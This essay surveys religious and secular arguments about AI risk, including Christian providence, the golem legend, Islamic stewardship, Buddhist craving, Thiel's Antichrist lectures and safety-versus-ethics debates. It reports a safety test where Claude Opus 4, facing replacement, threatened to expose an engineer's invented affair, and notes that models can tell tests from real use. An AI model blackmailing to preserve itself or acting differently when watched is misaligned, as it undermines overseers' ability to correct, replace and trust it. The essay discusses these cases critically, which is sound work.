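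Within this framework, it is harder to say whether political action could succeed. If God has foretold a world ruler, no law will prevent one from arising. But Revelation urges believers to refuse the beast's mark, so resistance can be a duty even when it cannot prevent the outcome. Belief in prophecy may therefore lead one church to campaign and another to wait. Many Christians reject this approach, and The Christian Post reported that Wright called speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern.

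### Providence

Providence is God's government of the world, by which he guides history to the end he has chosen. Some Christians use it to argue that AI can't wipe out humanity. They reason, roughly, that God keeps his promises, and he has promised that Christ will return and that people will be alive to meet him, so nothing, including AI, will destroy everyone first.

In *Is AI the end of the world?*, written for the British Christian charity CARE, Dan Wells argues that the end of history will come by God's command and is "not going to come through the medium of AI". John Lennox is also confident, in *The End of the World?*, that no man-made technology will end history. In *Will Humanity Face Extinction?*, published by Christ and Pop Culture, the writer admits to staying calm about such threats because Christ will probably return before they can happen.

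Other believers accept the doctrine but don't think it rules out AI ending the world. Faithroot's *No AI won’t wipe out humanity* (2023) agrees that God alone decides when the world ends, but allows that he might use AI as the direct cause. It adds that humanity would still survive in the resurrection. This reassures only people who expect a resurrection, and it leaves open an event that everyone else would call extinction.

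Britt takes a middle position. Jesus says in Matthew 24:22 that unless God shortened the last days, "no flesh would be saved". Britt reads this as confirmation that forecasts of doom describe where human efforts would lead if God left people alone, and as a promise that God will intervene before AI or anything else destroys humanity. His United Church of God is outside the Protestant mainstream, but his reading shows how a Christian can accept most of the safety researchers' forecast and reject only the prediction that humanity will be destroyed. He advises staying spiritually awake and testing every claim against the Bible.

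Even if the promise is true, it guarantees only that some people will remain alive until Christ returns. Christians have long accepted that God permits disasters short of extinction, such as the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would also be compatible with the promise. A believer may therefore rule out extinction on religious grounds and still have reason to fear losing control to AI.

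Southern Baptists have expressed both confidence and worry about AI. In the 2019 statement they wrote that Christians "must not fear the future or any technological development". Russell Moore, then president of the commission that released it, said around the same time that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. Both remarks can be sincere, because someone can trust that God will prevail and still not know what will happen to their children in the meantime.

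Dan Wells describes a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model, on learning that engineers would replace it, threatened to expose an engineer's affair, which had been invented for the test. Yet he traces the danger to sinful human hearts, not rogue computers, and so asks developers to build in safeguards. His diagnosis works well for fraud and warfare but less well for the blackmail test, since nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone. Even if human sin lay behind the developers' haste or the training data, engineers would still need to find out why the model did it.

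Some Christians think relying on providence is a mistake. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* argues that faith in providence must now coexist with the knowledge that human choices could destroy humanity's future. It follows John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian who held that Christian doctrine can develop without abandoning its principles. The article adds that anyone who dismisses such a disaster as science fiction and turns out to be wrong will not get another chance.

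A defender of providence can reply that this treats prophecy only as a forecast of human behaviour, when it also states what God will do. If God acts in history, a believer can reasonably think extinction less likely than an atheist with the same technical knowledge would.

But God might act through people. Thing of Things' *Christians and effective altruism* makes this argument, citing Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery, and adds that Christians may know God will save humanity from extinction without knowing how. A Christian engineer might then conclude that God wants her to do AI safety work. This seems the better reading of the tradition, since Christians who trust God with their health generally also see a doctor.

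Belief in providence can even be a reason for enthusiasm about AI. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion article, starts from the belief that Christ will have the final word and goes on to consider how Christians can use AI to spread the gospel. Belief in providence can equally be a reason to think that AI development could stop. The article on providence in *Image and Artifact* denies that "an impersonal technological inevitability" rules history. A Christian who believes this would not accept a company's claim that it must build superintelligence because someone will build it anyway.

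### Christian scientists on extinction

The people Evangelicals Now interviewed in September 2026 disagree about how seriously to take predictions of extinction, and the doubters rely more on ordinary evidence than on providence. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, distrusts AI companies' sudden interest in caution but accepts that AI "potentially endangers much". Wyatt also doubts that AI will cause extinction but fears other serious harm.

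Watts went furthest. Besides blaming materialism for the belief in superintelligence, he argued that a superintelligence could replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without electricity for millennia. He added that if superintelligent robots did exist, rival factions would probably destroy one another.

Neither argument is very reassuring. Far fewer people were alive before electricity, and modern cities depend on it for water, food and medicine. A war between superintelligent factions could also kill many bystanders, as a nuclear war between two countries would harm others. Watts may still be right that superintelligence is not inevitable. To show it, he would need evidence about the limits of AI systems, since a person can believe in the soul and still think a machine without one could outperform people at planning or hacking.

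### The golem in Jewish thought

In Jewish legend a golem is a figure, usually of clay, that a learned man brings to life with sacred letters. An early version appears in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. The sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The passage begins with Rava's claim that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and it doesn't condemn him, so in this account making an artificial man is not in itself a crime against God.

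Rabbi Zeira identified the creature by its silence. That test would not work on a chatbot, and *Image and Artifact* would say that fluent speech proves nothing about a mind anyway.

Later storytellers made the golem a servant and added a way to shut it down. In one version, its maker writes *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead, then erases the first letter to leave *met*, "dead". In a Polish variant that the folklorist Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows every day until its maker can no longer reach its forehead. The maker orders it to take off his boots and erases the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls and crushes him.

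The golem story is one of the closest religious parallels to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. The golem has no wicked intentions and obeys to the end, but its maker waits too long to shut it down, and doing so then kills him. *Image and Artifact* correctly notes that the most famous version, in which Rabbi Judah Loew makes a golem in sixteenth-century Prague, is largely a nineteenth-century literary creation.

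Wiener took the title of *God and Golem, Inc.* from the golem legend and called the machine a modern counterpart of the Prague golem. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener feared that machines would likewise grant a wish exactly as phrased. Grimm's story is about a different danger. The golem grows until its maker can no longer stop it safely, and a perfectly worded instruction would not have saved him from being crushed by the clay.

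Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, made the comparison in a lighter tone. When the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, inaugurated a new computer in 1965, he proposed naming it Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One. He observed that the rabbis had worked with the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while the engineers needed only the digits 0 and 1. He ended his speech by asking the golem and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

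Scholem was giving a blessing, and he didn't ask anyone to switch the machine off. Jewish signatories of the 2025 Rome statement, including Rabbi David Bashevkin and the Israeli writer Micah Goodman, took a similar position, combining a demand for human control with a belief in human co-creation. Jewish hopes for the end of history also differ in emphasis from Hutchinson's sermon. SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse* describes the messianic age in Judaism as a time of universal peace, and quotes Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. A Jewish reader could cite the prophecy in favour of an AI that helps to end war, or against an arms race to build one.

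The golem is a story that people can adapt to most opinions about technology. Rabbis have no agreed teaching on losing control of AI.

### Muslim arguments about stewardship and accountability

Richardson (2026), in *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, argues that religious traditions agree that technology must serve people, not replace them. She had asked Claude what various religions thought about AI, and found some of its summaries slightly wrong and others false. This agreement among traditions is too general to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, so the particular texts matter.

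In the second chapter of the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. Many modern Muslims translate the word as "steward". The angels ask why he would choose a creature that will cause corruption and shed blood, and God replies that he knows what they do not. Muslims can conclude from this exchange that humans have a high task and may perform it very badly.

Another passage, in chapter 33, describes a "trust" that God offered to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refused it out of fear, but human beings accepted it. Muslims commonly connect the trust with moral responsibility, for which God will call each person to account. In a well-known saying, Muhammad compares every person to a shepherd who must answer for his flock.

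Applied to AI, these texts support a strict rule of accountability. A developer could not tell God that the model had made the decision. The evangelicals of 2019 and the Vatican reached the same rule. Muslims share the concern about idolatry, since *shirk*, treating anything as God's partner, is among the gravest sins in Islam.

Some general maxims of Islamic law could apply to a halt in AI research. One holds that preventing harm takes priority over gaining benefits, so a jurist who considered an AI catastrophe a serious possibility could use it to forbid the most dangerous research, whatever cures that research might bring. Another holds that doubt does not overrule certainty, which a jurist who thought the catastrophe speculative could use to permit the research. Jurists can use these maxims to reason about the danger, but they still have to learn from others how likely it is.

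A popular tradition suggests that Muslims who believe God has decreed everything should still take precautions. A man asks Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. Some Christians give a similar answer about providence.

Sunni Islam, to which most Muslims belong, has no body that could issue a counterpart to the Vatican's note, and Muslim religious writers appear to have said little so far about loss of control. The texts on stewardship would support human control of AI but contain no guidance on how to keep it.

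### Buddhist arguments about craving, care and suffering

Buddhist teaching begins with suffering, not with a creator whose image people bear or whose place they might usurp. In what Buddhists regard as his first sermon, the Buddha traces suffering to craving and teaches that it ends when craving ends. A Buddhist critic of AI would therefore ask which desires the technology serves and strengthens.

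The Buddhist account of craving could apply to AI at several levels. Companies may build too fast because they crave wealth or dominance. Users may return to a chatbot compulsively because its makers designed it to hold their attention. People who hope to live forever by uploading their minds would be clinging to the self that Buddhists are supposed to let go of. An evangelical would also reject that hope, but for an incompatible reason, as a counterfeit of the resurrection.

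A machine might also pursue a goal without limit. Dan Wells and Britt both cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything on earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Such a system would resemble a person driven by craving, but it might feel nothing. Meditation could make its developers less reckless, but it would not correct the system's goal once they had set it wrongly.

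Care is the more promising idea for design. An early Buddhist text on loving-kindness asks people to protect all living beings as a mother protects her only child. A developer might try to build AI that has this kind of concern instead of a narrow target. The developer would then face the difficulty Wiener identified, of specifying or teaching "care" so that a powerful system did not misread it. For example, an AI that set out to end suffering by the shortest route could kill the beings who suffer.

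A Buddhist would have strong grounds to reject that conclusion. The first of the five basic precepts is not to kill, and in traditional belief death leads to rebirth, so killing everyone would not end suffering. Buddhists also extend concern to all sentient beings, which would include an AI if it could suffer. The evangelicals of 2019, by contrast, denied that AI could ever have the worth of a human being.

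Buddhism contains no promise like the one in Matthew 24. One early discourse describes a distant future in which additional suns appear until the whole earth burns up, as a lesson that nothing lasts. Because attachment causes suffering, a Buddhist may face possible extinction calmly, but could not claim that it will not happen. Compassion still requires practical efforts to prevent it, which could include regulation or a pause in AI development.

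Buddhist schools have no common authority. Buddhist and Muslim writers both appear to have said little about humans losing control of AI. These arguments mostly extend old teachings to a case the teachers never considered.

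## The argument that calls to restrain AI serve the Antichrist

Christians who link AI with the Antichrist usually fear the machines themselves or a ruler who might use them. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is more afraid of the people who want to stop AI. He argues that the Antichrist will gain power by promising to save humanity from disaster, and that people who constantly warn of disaster are preparing the way.

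Thiel made this case in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and recordings soon reached the press. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quoted his view that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

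He lectured on the subject again in Rome in March 2026 and in Nashville that October. In Nashville he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo, who supports regulation, of exploiting the unpopularity of AI, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*.

### The Antichrist and the restrainer

The word "Antichrist" first appears in the New Testament letters of John, which say that many antichrists have already come. Jay Michaelson, in an essay for Arc Magazine, explains that later Christians took other biblical prophecies of a wicked ruler, such as those in the Book of Daniel, to mean the same figure. Thiel uses the term broadly. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he said the Antichrist could be a final dictator, a type of person (such as Nero) or a system such as communism. Each involves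 the ambition to create a single world state.

*Katechon* is Greek for "restrainer". In the Second Letter to the Thessalonians, a restrainer holds back a "lawless one", whom Christians have often identified with the Antichrist. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes that Paul, the letter's traditional author, never says what the restrainer is. Christians first took it to be the Roman Empire.

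Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who allied himself with the Nazis in 1933, made the idea popular again. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025) explains that Schmitt identified the Antichrist with a universal world order and wanted several large empires to prevent such an order. Palaver is a critic of Schmitt, but he introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago, according to *Corrupting the Katechon* (Farrow, 2026).

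Thiel shares Schmitt's belief that a politically unified world would be the Antichrist's work, and he too looks for a katechon, a power that can prevent it. He suggests that anti-communism played this part during the Cold War. He considers the United States a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because it leads the resistance to a world state but also has the military and financial power to become one.

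### Thiel's reasoning

The Hoover interview contains the clearest version of the argument. Thiel begins with a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who promises peace and comes to rule the world. Thiel admires the story but thinks it doesn't plausibly explain why everyone submits to the Antichrist, who wins people over with hypnotic speeches.

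Thiel thinks events since 1945 supply the missing explanation. Nuclear weapons made it possible to imagine humans destroying the world, and people who are frightened enough will accept a government they would otherwise reject. He calls "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's First Letter to the Thessalonians, the Antichrist's slogan. That promise would not have persuaded people to give up much in 1750, but it is far more powerful if the alternative is the destruction of everything.

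Thiel's modern example is Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which holds that effective global governance may be necessary to keep people from using extremely destructive technologies. Thiel infers that a world authority could stop dangerous AI only by monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". He compares such a state to East Germany and expects it would also set very high taxes, since nobody could move away.

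Thiel repeated the main point to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. In the passage Matthew d'Ancona quotes, he said that "one-world governance" is people's default solution to every existential risk, and that a totalitarian world state therefore belongs on the list of risks too.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe illustrate the argument with fiction in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in the American religious journal *First Things*. One example is the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire stages a fake alien attack that kills millions in New York, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe also discuss the 1946 film *One World or None*. They rephrase its title as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say a Christian should answer "Neither".

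This is an example of framing in Entman's sense. Both questions offer the same two outcomes, but the film's wording makes a world state sound like the only alternative to extinction. Thiel's makes both outcomes sound terrible, which gives people a reason to look for a third.

Thiel can call people legionnaires without thinking they mean any harm. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that Thiel portrays them as unwitting helpers who build institutions that a tyrant could later take over.

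### Fear and world government

Fear does lead people to give up freedoms. Thiel's example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which extended financial surveillance. In *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, the Christian commentator Jerry Bowyer agrees that fear leaves people vulnerable to a leader who offers safety in exchange for liberty.

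Restraining AI is a long way from creating a world state. After the Second World War, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed with those who said that only a world government could prevent atomic war. Governments feared nuclear war for decades, but neither the war nor a world government came. This supports Thiel's claim that a third way can exist. But it counts against his claim that fear of annihilation drives people to accept a single authority, since few fears have been as strong or lasted as long.

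### Whether AI regulation needs a world state

Most AI regulation does not require a world government. SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, would have applied only in California. A national parliament can require companies to test their models or pay for the damage they cause, and voters can replace the politicians who passed the law. *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes a similar point about the Paris climate agreement, which countries carry out through their own legislatures and courts.

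Yudkowsky has called for an international treaty to stop all companies from racing to superintelligence, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. To stop the race, such a treaty would have to be much stronger than the Paris agreement, under which countries can miss their targets without much penalty. It would need inspections and some way to punish cheating.

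The technology determines how intrusive inspections would have to be. Developers now train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which are far easier to find than a person using a home computer. If a small group could build superintelligence with ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch many more people, and Thiel's fear of universal surveillance would be much more reasonable. His objection is therefore strong against a permanent worldwide ban on technology that small groups could build, but weak against national safety tests.

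Thiel also has a more ordinary objection to restraint. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in summer 2026, he said that Pope Leo's criticism of AI was inadvertently serving the Chinese Communist Party, according to Raw Story's *Billionaire Trump ally melts down in spat with pope* (2026). An agreement that included China would answer this objection, but he fears such an agreement would grow into a world government, so his two objections together leave little room for slowing down.

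### The case of arms control

In Thiel and Wolfe's account, President John F. Kennedy revived the "one world" project. In a June 1963 speech, Kennedy said he hoped for lasting peace and an international system under which countries could abolish their weapons, and he announced talks in Moscow on nuclear testing. Two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

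Kennedy warned of catastrophe and proposed an international remedy, which is what Thiel accuses Yudkowsky of doing. The resulting test ban was a narrow agreement between governments that remained independent and hostile to one another. Anyone who thinks such warnings serve the Antichrist would have to condemn Kennedy's part in the ban too, or explain why an AI treaty would be different.

Thiel might not condemn an AI treaty. He told Hoover that he did not want a nuclear war with China and that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, provided that their negotiators do not believe in free trade and hold out for good terms. A suspicious negotiator could also hold out for good terms in an AI treaty, such as a right to withdraw. The disagreement would then be about the treaty's terms, and calling its supporters legionnaires of the Antichrist would not help to settle it.

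### The biblical and theological objections

Michaelson thinks Thiel misreads the verse about peace and safety. Paul writes that people, not the Antichrist, will be saying these words when destruction suddenly arrives, and he tells his readers to stay alert. On this reading, the verse criticizes complacency, so it does not apply to Yudkowsky, who is not complacent.

Solovyov's story is also weak support for the argument. His Antichrist does promise peace, but Thiel himself added the idea that fear of Armageddon brings the Antichrist to power, so the story cannot be evidence for that idea. In the story, an elder exposes the Antichrist by asking what he believes about Christ, which he cannot answer, rather than by examining his policies.

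In their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things, Thiel and Wolfe claim that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. They mention AI only once, as one of several dangers that young people fear, and do not discuss regulating it, although Lichtenberg read the essay as an attack on regulators.

The theologian Farrow objects to the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon because the two come together in the Bible, so the answer to Thiel's question is "both". Thiel partly accepts this. He told Hoover that in the biblical accounts the Antichrist comes first, and that the world state then fails and Armageddon follows anyway, perhaps because "the AI goes mad". Farrow's other objection is harder to answer. He says that Thiel and Wolfe cast entrepreneurs as the katechon, and he doubts that companies such as Palantir, which gather vast amounts of data,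 will protect anybody's liberty.

Palaver worries more about what happens when people treat a restrainer, or katechon, as holy. He sees the katechon as a human force that uses some violence to prevent worse violence and should not be worshipped. In March 2024 a council chaired by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church called the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and Russia a katechon. Palaver credits Thiel with seeing that a katechon can turn into the Antichrist, but thinks Thiel still relies too much on political power. Palaver would prefer nations to give up some sovereignty and cooperate without a central world state, while the church sets an example of renouncing violence. If that is possible, Thiel is wrong to treat international cooperation as a step towards tyranny. But Palaver does not explain what a peaceful country should do about a rival that refuses to cooperate.

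Chua-Eoan (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* that church institutions in Rome, including a pontifical university, distanced themselves from Thiel's lectures there. Protestants have also objected. In *The Antichrist?* (Evangelicals Now, 2026), Leonardo De Chirico said that Thiel aspires to lead a movement that mixes end-times ideas with a politics of rule by the rich.

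Yudkowsky made a similar point when The Washington Post asked him to respond. He said that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* reprinted the reply. His reply is a fair answer to the theology but does not address the political worry, which an atheist could share.

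### Thiel's money and motives

Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's work. In 2005 he began giving money to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2006 he helped it start a conference on the future of AI. Gizmodo finds this history funny and calls Thiel's idea of the Antichrist self-serving, arguing that his Antichrist is always someone who threatens his business.

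Lichtenberg agrees that the Antichrist of the lectures looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. The lectures contain some support for this, since Thiel included tax treaties and financial surveillance in an "Antichrist-like system" and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. Yet Palantir sells surveillance technology to governments, and Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use it. Thiel conceded in the lectures that companies like PayPal and Palantir get "partially co-opted".

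These interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false. There is some evidence that he is sincere. He was writing about the need for a Christian statesman in 2007, long before the current dispute over AI rules, and he told an audience in Cambridge that defeating the Antichrist is the most important thing he can do with his money, according to The Spectator's *Can Peter Thiel stop the Antichrist?*.

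Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that the argument ends debate, because people who believe that regulators serve the Antichrist will not discuss with them whether a particular rule is well designed.

### How likely the danger is

The argument concerns the harm that one response to a danger might do, so even if every step were sound, it would not show whether AI is dangerous. A dictator might exploit panic about an asteroid heading for Earth, but the asteroid would still be coming. Bowyer goes further and says that people fear "Armageddon" too much. That claim is about the size of the danger, so it needs evidence about AI.

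Thiel argues that the Antichrist deserves priority because people neglect the danger of a world state. They discuss Armageddon freely, he says, but anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds as if they come from another planet. However, people may neglect a danger because it is unlikely, and they also discuss this one under other names. Bostrom, for example, considered the risk that a strong world government could become a tyranny, and a permanent global tyranny would count as an existential risk under the usual definition.

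Thiel's estimate of AI's importance probably matters more than his theology. He told Douthat that fears of an AI apocalypse should be taken seriously, but that AI was roughly as big as the internet in the late 1990s. If so, a worldwide ban would be a huge overreaction. The comparison has become harder to defend since he made it. A person who expects superintelligence will reasonably accept more restrictions.

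### Thiel's best answer

Thiel can reply that he never asked anyone to ignore the dangers of technology. He told Hoover that people should worry about both catastrophe and the world state, and that stopping technology would be more dangerous than developing it. He expects that without economic growth, people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics would become more autocratic. The Catholic Herald (2026) argues, in sympathy with Thiel, that new technologies keep creating new centres of power, so a society that stops inventing will gradually come under the control of a single one.

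This is a serious argument against stopping technology in general, but it is less convincing against limits on superintelligence, since a country could accept those and still develop new medicines, reactors and ordinary software. Thiel doubts that this would be enough, because he sees little progress outside AI. But he has not described his third way in detail. In the lectures he declined to offer a "systematic formula", and he and Wolfe end their first essay by hoping for new miracles and new technologies.

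AI may also concentrate power. Thiel has said he is uncomfortable with a future in which only the next large language models matter, because it would leave a few companies in charge. Christiano's takeover would be worse, because no government could overrule the AI systems. Thiel objects to a world state because it would be "a power with no check", and an unstoppable superintelligence would be one too. Someone who shares his fear of tyranny therefore has a good reason to support limits on AI, as long as independent governments and courts survive to enforce them.

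## Secular accounts of the danger

Secular speakers disagree about AI as much as religious ones do. Some worry about people who might live millions of years from now, and others about job applicants whom biased programs will soon reject.

### The value of humanity's long future

In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of future generations, but people now have weapons that could prevent those generations from living. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential risks.

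Ord's main example comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 a US warship dropped warning charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, and its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to fire it on the three other submarines. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Ord concludes that humanity can't rely on such luck and, because existential risks allow no second chances, needs foresight, global coordination and lasting institutions.

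Ord's moral judgement concerns people who cannot defend themselves. He came to the subject from work on global poverty, and thinks future people may be even more powerless than today's poor. He says his book is not a "morality tale about our technological hubris", which separates him from preachers who cite Babel. He welcomes humanity's growing power and wants its wisdom to catch up.

The numbers in this argument can be enormous. In 2013 Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives on average.

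Numbers this large would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. Shulman and Thornley accept this objection in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide policy. But they argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports more spending on prevention. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 300 million citizens is an expected loss of three million lives, even without counting their descendants.

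Bostrom's work shows that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whose lives count. He once proposed that people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this rule on the grounds that other projects may do as much for the long future. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by contrast, considers only people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery" for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this position abhorrent. The comparison with surgery also omits consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but most people have no say in whether a company builds superintelligence.

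### Powerful machines without adequate controls

In his 1960 warning, Wiener treated dangerous machines as an engineering problem, as many researchers still do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual argument in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). As AI systems become more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Training may reward the wrong behaviour, or produce a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. Since money and computing power help with almost any goal, such a system may try to gather them in ways that harm people.

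The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious. On this view, developers who release a system without knowing whether it is safe are negligent, as builders would be if they opened a bridge without knowing whether it would hold. The remedies are testing, monitoring and reliable ways to correct or stop a system.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found much continuity with older engineering. The largest group of papers dealt with faulty or unusual data. The smallest of the eight categories, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether a system will accept correction. The search ended in November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, so the review probably understates how much research there is on loss of control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that if people associate safety with extinction, those who doubt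 the extinction forecasts will resist ordinary safety measures too.

Critics can object that aircraft engineers learn from crashes, and that an aircraft doesn't behave better when an inspector is watching. AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a partial reply from engineers. In "sandwiching" experiments, a non-expert supervises a model that knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and the expert then checks the results. Researchers hope that methods that work there will also work where no human expert exists, but the experiments can't show that such a large step is safe.

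### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord said he expected engineered pandemics and "unaligned" AI, whose goals conflict with people's, to join nuclear weapons and climate change as dangers created by humanity.

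In one secular account, AI is a danger that no country can contain alone, and rivalry between states makes it worse. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, the argument goes, so they should negotiate. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox explain that the group's scenario includes a verified agreement between the United States and China. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a global security structure that keeps competitors stable.

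Verification takes ingenuity. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that arms-control negotiators had realized they could saw weapons in half in view of the other side's spy planes.

Bristow and colleagues note that many AI ethics researchers consider the nuclear analogy faulty. Unlike a bomb, AI is useful in places such as hospitals, spreads as software and can behave in ways its makers did not expect. Wang adds that talk of an AI race with China can raise tensions and may increase existential risk as much as reduce it.

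A defender can answer that the comparison is about how much priority governments should give to AI, and that pandemics and nuclear war are also very different from each other. This is a good answer, but it means the comparison provides no evidence that AI could kill everyone. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the engineering argument.

### Present harms and corporate power

The AI ethics community usually traces AI's present harms to social causes. Bristow and colleagues describe this view as holding that AI reflects human prejudice and inequality and makes them worse. Wang adds that marginalised people often suffer even when a system is working normally. A welfare office's software, for example, might treat poor applicants unfairly without ever malfunctioning.

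The moral judgement is that such treatment is unjust and that developers are responsible because they could have chosen differently. Wang's remedies include banning some uses of AI and strengthening employment law.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, extends this suspicion of companies to their warnings. He considers it misdirection when Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, call their technology an existential threat but talk like "passive witnesses" to a danger that someone else should prevent.

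The quarrel between the safety and ethics communities became much more public after the pause letter of March 2023, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Critics replied that the letter drew attention from existing harms to speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues collected complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers describe the safety community as mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, who have little reason to notice harms that fall on minorities. They also accuse the safety community of diverting money and regulators' attention. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without good arguments, and use phrases such as "spicy autocorrect" instead of seriously considering what language models might become.

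Safety researchers also compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Fair hiring software would be of little use after an AI takeover. The ethics researchers' best reply is that present harms are certain, and that a company that escapes responsibility for them is unlikely to be careful about larger ones.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to end the division by defining AI safety to include any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, and they would judge each project on its merits. That would bring more people into the discussion, but a funder would still have to weigh a limited harm that is certain against an enormous one that is not.

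### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and catastrophic visions of superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but they see it as a tool that people can and should control.

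Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Capabilities can therefore improve quickly while society changes slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reported that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

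On this view, the main dangers are accidents, misuse, arms races and familiar ills of capitalism such as inequality. These dangers come from how people and institutions use AI, and those people and institutions remain responsible because the technology does not determine its own future. The remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and adapt to harms nobody predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The legal review Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't count against laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

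The AI Futures Project's main objection, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and that the resulting models will overturn any estimate of what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI come from outside the technology. For example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the view that AI could speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still took years. They also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends their approach as one to keep "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI.

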